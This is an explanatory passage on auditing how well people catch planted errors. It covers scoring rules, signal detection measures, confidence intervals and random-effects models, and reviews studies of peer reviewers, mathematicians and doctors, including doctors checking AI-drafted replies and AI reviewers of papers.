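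One workable strict rule counts an error as named if someone who read only the comment and the answer would know what to correct. Only the first comment passes. A looser rule also counts comments that only point to the right place, so the second doctor gets credit. The auditor should write down both rules, with examples, before reading any responses, and report the detection rate under each. If the strict rate is 45% and the loose rate is 60%, the reader can see that the choice of rule changes the result by 15 percentage points.

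Two people should then classify every comment separately, without knowing who wrote it or which group the rater belongs to. A coder may read more into "be careful with painkillers" from a cardiologist than from a layperson. In the 2004 trial, Schroter and colleagues had two researchers count the planted errors in each review without knowing the reviewer or the reviewer's training group. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two editors who scored the general quality of the same reviews reached only 0.65, so it is evidently easier to decide whether a review mentions a particular flaw than whether the review is good.

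The coders can still be too generous. To test this, the auditor can mix in comments that raters made on the unaltered version and ask the coders to compare them with the same answer key. That version doesn't contain the planted errors, so the share of these comments coded as catches measures how often a vague remark matches the key by luck.

Low ratings given without naming an error also need to be compared with ratings of the unaltered answers. Suppose raters give a 1 or a 2 to 45% of altered answers and to 20% of the same answers unaltered. The planted errors then account for about 25 percentage points of the low ratings, and other things the raters disliked account for the remaining 20. The auditor can credit the group with the 25-point difference but can't tell which raters saw the error. If each rater instead has to pick the original over the altered answer, the score expected from guessing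 is 50%.

### Why the detection rate alone misleads

Suppose rater A catches 70% of planted errors and raises false alarms on 10% of clean controls, while rater B catches 85% and raises false alarms on 40%. On 100 altered and 100 clean texts, B catches 15 more errors than A but wrongly rejects 30 more clean texts. Detection rate alone ranks B higher because it does not count false alarms.

Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell faulty texts from sound ones from her readiness to call a text faulty. It assumes that each text gives her some impression of wrongness, that faulty texts give a stronger impression on average, and that she flags a text when the impression passes her threshold. The impressions from each kind of text follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The measure of ability is d' (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the centres of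 the two curves:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The response criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means she flags readily. For rater A, d' is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81 when calculated from the unrounded values.

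| Rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 |

A is better at telling texts with errors from clean ones, while B flags more texts. If the model holds, A would catch about 94% of the errors by flagging as readily as B, who raises false alarms on 40% of clean texts, and B would catch about 50% by being as cautious as A. An employer who wants to catch more errors should therefore ask A to flag more readily before hiring more people like B. Changing a threshold may take only an instruction, while raising d' usually takes better raters, more time or better references.

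For the mammograms, the same calculation gives a d' of about 1.37 and a c of 0.16 in the clinic (70% hits, 20% false alarms), and 1.79 and −0.28 in the laboratory (88% hits, 27% false alarms). The criterion moved as the prevalence effect predicts, but d' also rose, which a change in prevalence alone would not normally cause. The quieter setting may have helped, or the rise may be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers.

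Hits and false alarms have to count the same response. If a hit means "named the planted error" and a false alarm means "made any criticism of a clean text", d' compares two different things. The simplest response to count is whether the rater marked the whole text as containing a serious error. A rater with no false alarms has no finite d', because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of texts with a planted error and the number of clean texts, before calculating the rates.

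### How many errors an audit needs

A doctor who catches 6 of 10 planted errors has a detection rate of 60%, but her long-run rate could easily be 40% or 80%. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty, and it works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For an observed share p among n errors, its limits are:

[p + k²/2n ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

with k = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 of 10, the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. For 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. Even a hundred errors cannot reliably separate a rater who catches 60% in the long run from one who catches 70%.

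An audit needs about as many clean controls as planted errors. Two false alarms on 20 controls give an interval of about 3% to 30%, while ten on 100 give about 6% to 17%. An audit with a hundred errors and five controls would measure hits fairly well but false alarms hardly at all, which would make d' nearly worthless. Breaking results down by type also widens the intervals. A hundred errors divided among ten types leave ten of each, so the interval for each type is as wide as the first doctor's.

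When several raters judge each text, their majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single rater would. If three raters each have a 40% chance of catching an error and judge independently, a majority catches it only 35% of the time. Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students missed more.

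### Responses that depend on one another

The Wilson interval assumes that responses are independent, but in an audit they rarely are. A tired rater may miss all four errors in one text, and a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw may stop looking for others. Responses from the same doctor or about the same error also tend to be similar, because some doctors are more careful than others and some errors are harder to catch.

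Suppose ten doctors each judge ten errors and together catch 60 of the 100. If responses from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 responses carry about as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 36, independent ones. The confidence interval for the catch rate widens from 50–69% to about 44–74%. If all ten doctors saw the same ten errors, the interval should be wider still, because the audit sampled only ten of the errors it could have used.

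A model with random effects estimates these dependencies from the data. In its simplest form, the probability p that rater i catches error j follows:

log[p / (1 − p)] = m + u(i) + v(j)

Here m sets the average level, u(i) is how much better or worse than average the rater is, and v(j) is how easy the error is. The auditor assumes that u and v each come from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of both curves. If each text contains several errors, the auditor adds a third term for the text, and preferably one for each pairing of rater and text, since a rater may have skimmed a particular text.

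The resulting interval for the average can apply to new raters and new errors like those in the audit. The model also pulls extreme scores towards the average, so a doctor who caught ten out of ten errors gets an estimate below 100%. A doctor who happened to receive easy errors gets less credit for catching them. With very few raters or errors, any model will estimate the widths poorly.

The same approach extends to false alarms. The auditor models the probability that a rater flags a text, setting x to ½ for altered texts and −½ for clean ones:

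z(probability of flagging) = −c + d' × x

Letting c and d' vary by rater shows whether raters differ mainly in ability or in strictness, but each rater has to see enough texts to reveal much about that individual. The fourteen radiologists saw only about eight inserted cases each, which was too few to compare one radiologist with another. Evans and colleagues could not control who read which case, and they treated the whole practice as a single observer.

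### Faults to look for in a published audit

An audit that reports only the raters who finished will tend to overstate how well the profession finds errors, and this fault is visible only in the account of who took part. In the 2004 trial, 609 of 1,256 reviewers agreed to take part. Those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its nine major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

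| Fault | How it shows in the report |
|---|---|
| Nobody measured false alarms | The authors give a detection rate but no result for unaltered texts |
| Errors were far more common than at work | Half the texts contained errors, or the authors do not give the share |
| Raters knew or guessed that they were being tested | The instructions asked them to find mistakes, or nobody asked afterwards what they had suspected |
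| The rule for a catch was loose | The authors count raters who "identified the issue", without examples or a second coder |
| Conditions were harder than at work | Raters could not search, although the errors included fabricated citations |
| The auditor kept only difficult errors | The methods mention a pilot after which the auditor dropped errors that were "too easy" |
| The sample was smaller than it looks | The authors count 1,000 judgments from 20 raters as 1,000 independent observations |
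| Many raters saw very few errors | The interval is narrow, but the conclusion about a whole profession rests on eight or nine errors |
| Weaker raters dropped out | The number of raters falls between rounds, and nobody compares those who left with those who stayed |
| Two conditions changed together | One group had both rarer errors and a different setting, and the authors credit the whole gap to one of them |

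## How often scientists catch planted errors

In four trials at medical journals, peer reviewers caught between 8% and 33% of the serious or subtle errors that researchers had planted in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn ran an early trial at the *BMJ*, and Schroter and colleagues ran a larger one there. Baxt and colleagues (1998) ran one at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran one at two orthopaedic journals.

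| Trial | Reviewers | Errors in each paper | Average found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 replied | 8 weaknesses | About 2 | About 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 262 received the paper | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors | About 33% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 took part | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in three papers | 29% to 33% |
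| Emerson and colleagues | 210 replied | 5 subtle errors | 0.41 or 0.85, depending on the paper's result | 8% or 17% |

The shares of planted errors caught are hard to compare across trials because each team wrote its own errors. None of the four trials included papers without planted errors, so they show how many planted errors reviewers missed but not how many of the reviewers' other criticisms were mistaken.

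### What *BMJ* reviewers caught and missed

Schroter and colleagues started from three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of different ways to organise clinical work. They chose topics relevant to every area of health care, such as medical records, so that few reviewers would be judging a subject outside their field. The resulting papers each contained nine major errors, enough that the researchers considered rejection the right recommendation.

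Houghton (2022) reports in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals, that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. They found about three of the nine major errors, but an average of only 0.85 to 1.09 of the five minor ones. Some reviewers may have noticed minor errors but left them out of their reports because the paper had much bigger problems.

In all three papers, reviewers most often caught the biased method of assigning patients to treatments, perhaps because this is one of the first things people learn to check in a randomised trial. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to find most major errors, particularly those concerning the study's context. Finding these presumably takes some knowledge of earlier research, which a reviewer can't get from the paper's methods section.

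Reviewers also differed a good deal. Houghton gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the paper in which they found an average of 2.58 major errors. If they had all been equally good and had found each error independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore probably much better or more thorough than others, so the average is a poor guide to how many errors any one reviewer would find.

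Editors usually consult more than one reviewer, which increases the share of errors caught. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of catching each error and worked independently, together they would catch 66% of the errors. The gain is smaller when reviewers tend to catch the same errors. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each error in one half of the set and no chance of catching the rest. Each reviewer still catches 30% on average, but three together catch only 47%. Since biased assignment was the error reviewers caught most often in all three *BMJ* papers, the second calculation is probably closer to what an editor would get.

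Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. In a study discussed in a later section, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a trial report, according to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*.

### How little training helped

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day of training, mailed a second group a package to study at home, and gave a third group no training. Both kinds of training covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

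| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Home-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Day of training | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers caught about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. The difference was 1.00 for the package (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37) and 0.83 for the day of training (0.47 to 1.19). The differences were smaller on the third paper, and were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first scores and the number of comparisons. Of the 141 workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% had expected their reviews to improve.

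Training had a clearer effect on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, 91% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Training may have worked partly by making reviewers more willing to call something an error, which would also have raised the number of planted errors they named. The trial didn't include a paper without planted errors, so it can't show whether trained reviewers also rejected sound work more often.

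Dropouts make the home-study package look somewhat better than it was. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some people who were given the package never opened it and then did not return the second review, which would leave the more diligent reviewers in the comparison.

Later summaries of research on reviewer training are no more encouraging. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, examined ten studies covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including the *BMJ* one, and found that training had no effect on the general quality of their reports. The results varied widely, and all four trials had a high risk of bias from dropouts, so a modest benefit remains possible.

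Longer training may help more. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research that linked extended study of epidemiology and statistics with better reviews. However, those reviewers were not randomly assigned to that training, and people who choose to study statistics may already have been more careful readers.

### Positive results and famous authors

Emerson and colleagues tested whether reviewers look less carefully for errors when a paper reports a success. They wrote two versions of a fictitious trial of antibiotics for patients having a joint replacement or spine surgery. All patients received a dose before the operation, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours. In one version, one regimen worked better than the other, and in the second version there was no clear difference. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same five errors in the same places.

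Raloff, reporting in *Journal bias* from the congress where the team presented its results, wrote that the reviewers knew a test manuscript might arrive during the year and could opt out, but nobody told them when it came. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of the two versions, and 210 returned a review. Those who read the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors, compared with 0.85 for those who read the other version. Reviewers of the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher score (8.24 against 7.53).

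The trial assigned versions to reviewers at random, so the reported result almost certainly caused the gap. The trial doesn't show whether reviewers relaxed when they saw a success or searched harder for faults when they saw a dull result and wanted grounds to reject the paper. Either way, an auditor should avoid planting most errors in texts with welcome conclusions, or most in texts with unwelcome ones, because that choice will partly determine the detection rate.

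Reviewers' recommendations showed a similar bias, with 97% favouring publication of the positive version and 80% favouring the other. The bias was clear at only one of the two journals, the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where the figures were 98% and 71%. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* they were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Researchers later tested whether famous names have a similar effect on reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics*. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 119 reviewers received a fabricated paper with five subtle errors, supposedly written by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend acceptance.

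They did not necessarily overlook more of the errors. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, hiding the authors' identities did not significantly change how many weaknesses reviewers found. It made them less likely to recommend rejection, the opposite of the orthopaedic result, perhaps because the names on that paper carried little prestige. Both trials suggest that knowing who wrote a paper can affect a reviewer's recommendation without affecting how many errors the reviewer finds.

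Language may matter too. Povl Riis, a former editor of a Danish medical journal, told Raloff about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers read the same paper in either English or their own language. They rated the English version higher and missed more of its planted errors. Riis described this as a bias, but reading in a second language is also harder and may leave reviewers with less attention for the statistics.

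### Reviewers who stop early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers Godlee and colleagues tested. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the *BMJ* that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to write a fuller review, but the editors never asked for one. Even if all three were among the eight planted weaknesses, the researchers would have scored her as missing five. She is sure that many other reviewers did much the same.

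Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. About two thirds of the reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper, so most of them could have stopped early.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two thirds of reviewers notice five of nine major errors, write down only three and recommend rejection. The other third notice two, write down both and do not recommend rejection. Reviewers would notice an average of four errors (44%), but the researchers would count an average of 2.67 (30%). That count would be close to the figure from the *BMJ* trial and would considerably understate how many errors reviewers noticed, though they would still have missed more than half.

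Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection listed fewer errors than those who did, and mostly failed to name even the biased assignment of patients. This is partial evidence against the idea that the counts were low mainly because reviewers stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had much less reason to stop, so if that were the main cause, they should have listed more errors.

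A large minority of reviewers passed papers with nine major errors, and stopping early is a poor explanation for what they missed. Many of the reviewers who rejected the papers may still have stopped early. People who find more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so this group would tend to have higher counts even if many of them didn't read to the end.

Stopping at a fatal flaw doesn't explain all the missed errors in the other trials either. In the antibiotics trial, most reviewers recommended publication and found less than one error in five, so few are likely to have stopped because of a fatal flaw. Some may have noticed a subtle error and thought it too small to mention. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, 16% of reviewers commented on none of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers who found none had no fatal flaw to stop at, although a few may have dismissed the paper for other reasons.

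Stopping early probably lowers the recorded detection rate, perhaps by a lot among reviewers who reject. An auditor who has to plant several errors in each text can ask raters to list every serious error they find, though this makes the task less realistic, and can report how many raters found at least one. If Greenhalgh stops at three, it matters little to an editor who only needs to know whether to publish, but it matters a good deal to an author who needs to correct the paper or a developer who wants the full list to train an AI critic.

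### Mathematicians judging flawed proofs

A flawed proof ought to be easier to audit than a flawed clinical trial, because a reader with the right training can usually find the error from the text alone. Take an argument that is meant to prove that n is even whenever n² is even, where n is a whole number:

> Suppose n is even, so that n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k², which is even.

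Every step is correct, but the argument proves the converse, that n² is even whenever n is even. Any mathematician who reads it carefully should reject it.

Readers are more likely to disagree when an argument has a gap. For example, an author may swap the order of a limit and an infinite sum without showing that this is allowed. The swap is valid for many functions but not all. One reader may consider it a routine step that the author need not spell out, while another may count the missing justification as an error.

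*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

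The confidence gap may arise because people who reject an argument can usually point to a particular step, while people who accept it have only failed to find one. Some of the mathematicians who accepted the argument may have overlooked the problem. Others may have seen it and decided it did not matter, as the difference between applied and pure mathematicians suggests. An auditor who counted every acceptance as a miss could therefore mistake a difference in standards for a lack of skill.

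Even short arguments can divide mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and beginning undergraduates as they judged whether arguments were valid, and found that the mathematicians sometimes appeared to disagree. (Students often do no better than chance at this task, according to *A summary of “Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs”*, a set of slides from a university reading group. A later section compares experts with laypeople.)

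Critics objected that the arguments in the eye-movement study were too short to show how experts work. Inglis and Alcock agreed that the arguments were much shorter than proofs in research papers, because first-year students had to be able to follow them. Mathematicians may read long proofs differently. In a large survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of respondents agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line. A mathematician who only skims a proof could easily miss a changed sign.

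Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the arguments using standard methods were valid. The standard arguments resemble clean controls in an audit, so this agreement suggests that mathematicians raise few false alarms on such proofs, but it does not show how often they would notice an error.

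Graders who see the same error may weigh it differently. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), professors marked seven proofs, and on five of them their scores differed by at least 3 points. The study attributes such differences partly to the difficulty of judging how serious an error was and what thinking had led the student to it. An auditor who counts a low mark as a catch therefore can't distinguish a professor who found an error and forgave it from one who never saw it.

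Watching mathematicians read a proof can show whether they paused at a faulty step before accepting it, which their final verdict would not reveal. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, observed eight mathematicians as they read arguments and judged whether they were valid. Eight people are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the larger studies are better evidence of how much mathematicians agree than of how many errors they catch.

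### Recent audits have tested AI reviewers

The newest planted-error audits of scientific papers tested only AI systems, so they provide no new figures on how often humans catch planted errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two AI models review them. The study also includes human scores, but these come from the conference's own reviewers, who never saw the planted errors.

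One likely reason is the time and expense of using human reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent almost two hours on each paper. Qualified reviewers are also hard to recruit. Litvak's best system, by contrast, cost about 30 cents per paper to run.

That system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, the weakest system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The 71% isn't directly comparable with the 29% to 33% from the *BMJ* trial, because the papers and the errors were different. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of them were right. A scientist who made that many criticisms of every paper would probably match more planted errors too.

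AI results also vary too much to stand in for human ones. The two models in Alharbi's study, both older than GPT-5.5, caught 12.1% of the errors when he asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when he added an instruction to check the numbers and figures against one another. In an earlier experiment, Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 papers, and the AI model they tested found 7 of the errors, according to Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review*. *FLAWS* reports that GPT-4 also did worse when Liu and Shah simply asked it to review the papers than when they asked it to look for errors.

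Human reviewers might also catch more errors if asked to look for them. The *BMJ* reviewers received the journal's standard guidance to give an opinion of the whole paper, and the trial did not test an instruction to search for mistakes. A journal could test this cheaply by planting one confirmed error in each of several papers, then giving half of the reviewers the usual guidance and asking the other half to look for mistakes. If it also gave the papers to an AI system and included control papers without planted errors, it would have the direct comparison of human and AI reviewers that the recent audits lack.

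## How often doctors catch planted errors

In recent studies, doctors caught between about a quarter and almost nine tenths of planted errors. The rates were high when doctors were searching radiology reports or clinical notes for mistakes and low when they were editing replies that an AI system had drafted for patients. Editing drafts is the closest of these tasks to rating AI answers.

### Editing AI drafts

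In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages like those patients send to their clinics online. Each came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which the trade magazine Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. In the third, the AI failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth, it treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

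The researchers knew which four drafts were faulty, so the exercise works like a planted-error audit even if the AI system made some of the mistakes itself. Each error remained in the replies of 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. This means 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts.

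Only one physician corrected all four errors, but this adds little information beyond the low detection rate. If each physician had an independent one-in-three chance of correcting each error, only about one in 81 would correct all four.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 13 physicians missed each error, at least four of them must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An auditor who treated any edit as evidence of careful checking would have wrongly recorded that these physicians caught the error.

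Some physicians may also have noticed an error and let it stand. A doctor might see a misspelled drug name and assume that the patient will understand it. This is much less likely with the child's ketoacidosis, which only five of the 20 physicians caught. The sample is too small to show that this error was the hardest to catch, because the 95% interval for five catches out of 20 (about 11% to 47%) overlaps with the interval for seven out of 20 (about 18% to 57%).

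In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians said the AI's drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted its performance and 80% said it reduced their mental workload. Although 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one reply with an error in it, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This would fit the prevalence effect, but the study can't confirm it because every physician saw the same mix of drafts. It also can't show much about the effect of trust, since nearly everyone trusted the tool. And because no comparison group wrote its own replies, the study can't rule out that some of the physicians who didn't correct the ketoacidosis draft would also have missed the diagnosis from the parent's message alone. If so, automation bias would explain less of the result than it seems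 to.

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer such messages, according to Medical Economics. Their doctors may catch more or fewer errors than the 20 physicians did. Errors are probably rarer at work than four in 18, which should make doctors miss a larger share of them. But a doctor who knows the child, and knows that the reply will reach a real family, has more reason to read it carefully.

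### Diagnosing with flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues ran the first of their trials, *Trust or Verify?*, in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and later published it in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half had access to the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

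Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

| Measure | Original suggestions | Errors in three of six suggestions | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
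|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first choice of diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures show how much the errors harmed the diagnoses, not how many errors the physicians caught. A physician who diagnosed a case correctly without opening the suggestion scored well but caught nothing. This probably happened often, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A physician could also realise that a suggestion was wrong but score badly because they had no better diagnosis.

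The averages also cover all six cases, although only three had flawed suggestions. If the errors did no harm in the other three, and both groups got 90.5% of those right, the group with flawed suggestions must have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases to average about 76% overall. The 62% is still not a detection rate, because it includes physicians who never saw the error, and some of the other 38% would have been wrong anyway. Physicians with the original suggestions also got about one case in ten wrong.

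No group worked without AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with mostly right advice. Some of the gap may come from help that the second group did not receive. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of the flawed cases correctly, for instance, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, and good suggestions would have raised it by about 15. An employer deciding whether to introduce such a tool would want both numbers.

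Scores varied more among physicians given flawed suggestions (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as would be expected if some followed a wrong suggestion completely and others ignored it. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had received it.

The timing of AI advice may matter as much as its accuracy. Researchers interviewed in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgment. Experienced clinicians did this too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial could choose when to look at the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues,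 even very experienced radiologists gave far fewer correct ratings when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

### Searching for errors

Doctors do much better when their job is to find the mistakes. Gertz and colleagues (2024) planted errors in a set of 200 radiology reports: omissions, added text, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents (doctors still in specialist training) caught 80.0%. It gives no false alarm rates for these readers.

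The fastest reader spent an average of 25.1 seconds on each report. High detection at that speed suggests that finding many of the errors took attention more than deep thought. Anyone who reads the sentence can see a spelling mistake, and a left-right confusion is easy to find if the report names the other side elsewhere. But if a report says "left wrist" throughout and the scan shows the right one, nobody can catch the error from the text. According to the review, software that compares the report with the image can likewise find errors that it could never find in the text alone.

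Clinical notes from *MEDEC* were harder. Ben Abacha and colleagues asked two doctors to decide whether each note contained an error, point to the sentence and write a correction. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time, and Doctor 2 did so 71.6% of the time. When an answer counted as correct only if it also identified the sentence containing any error, Doctor 1 scored 65.9% and Doctor 2 scored 66.8%.

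Accuracy combines errors caught with clean notes left alone, so it matters how many notes were clean. In the full test set of 925 notes, 48.7% were. The doctors together judged 569, and their results suggest that very few of those were clean. The published percentages for each type of error and each part of the collection fit a single set of whole numbers:

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
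| Notes judged | 255 | 310 |
| Notes with a planted error | 238 | 288 |
| Said there was an error | 193 (81%) | 206 (72%) |
| Pointed to the right sentence | 158 (66%) | 191 (66%) |
| False alarms on clean notes | 7 of 17 | 6 of 22 |

These counts are reconstructed and total four notes fewer than the 569 that Ben Abacha and colleagues report. If they are right, 93% of the notes contained an error, and someone who marked every note as faulty would have been more accurate than either doctor. Finding the sentence containing the error is much harder by luck, so 66% is the better estimate of how many errors the doctors caught. The false alarm rates of 41% and 27% are based on too few error-free notes to be reliable.

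The same counts weaken Ben Abacha and colleagues' conclusion that the doctors outperformed the AI models of 2024. The researchers scored the models on the full test set, where about half of the notes were clean. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged at least 93% of the errors of each type, but its accuracy was 67.5% because it also flagged many clean notes. It would have lost far fewer points on a set with hardly any clean notes, and would probably have scored higher than both doctors.

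Doctor 1 had particular trouble with the notes from real hospitals. In about a third of them, this doctor correctly said that there was an error but picked the wrong sentence. These errors had to contradict other parts of the note, so Doctor 1 may have noticed that two sentences disagreed but misjudged which was wrong. Doctor 1 may also have objected to something unrelated to the planted error. Doctor 2 seldom had this problem, so it may reflect Doctor 1's habits more than the notes.

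A few of the misses may be reasonable disagreements. In one note, a 50-year-old woman has heartburn, fatigue and mild anaemia. According to the answer key, she needs an endoscopy, but the altered note has her take a stool blood test instead. Doctor 1 objected only that nobody had followed up her earlier cervical biopsy, and Doctor 2 accepted the note as correct, so both were counted as missing the planted error. But the error came from a multiple-choice exam, where a wrong option can be the second-best thing to do. A doctor who would order the stool test first is in a similar position to the mathematicians who accepted a proof with a missing justification.

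### Omissions in AI-written notes

Many doctors now use software, often called an AI scribe, that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before approving it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of such tools and the speech recognition behind them. Most of the errors were omissions. It reports that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something relevant that the note left out, and 1.47% of note sentences contained something invented.

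The researchers judged that 44% of invented sentences could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of omissions. That works out to about 0.65 serious inventions per hundred sentences of the note and 0.58 serious omissions per hundred sentences of the transcript. Because a transcript is usually much longer than the note, omissions probably account for most of the serious errors, and an audit that plants only false statements would leave them out.

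O'Kane and colleagues conclude that doctors reviewing work still miss serious errors, even in simulations, and that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the doctor has to recognise that something is absent. This explanation is plausible, but they do not support it with separate detection rates for omissions and false statements. They also have low confidence in the evidence on accuracy, most of which comes from simulations and single-site studies.

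Human review can still remove many errors. In one study, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition can substitute a word that makes no sense in the sentence, which can alert the reader. Other errors leave a sentence that makes sense, as when one system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. If a note omits an allergy, nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

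If a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once gave her a severe rash, and an auditor deletes this from the draft note, a rater who sees only the note can't detect the omission. The rater needs the transcript or the recording, and enough time to use it. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is too short to replay a fifteen-minute consultation. Most presumably relied on memory or skimmed the transcript.

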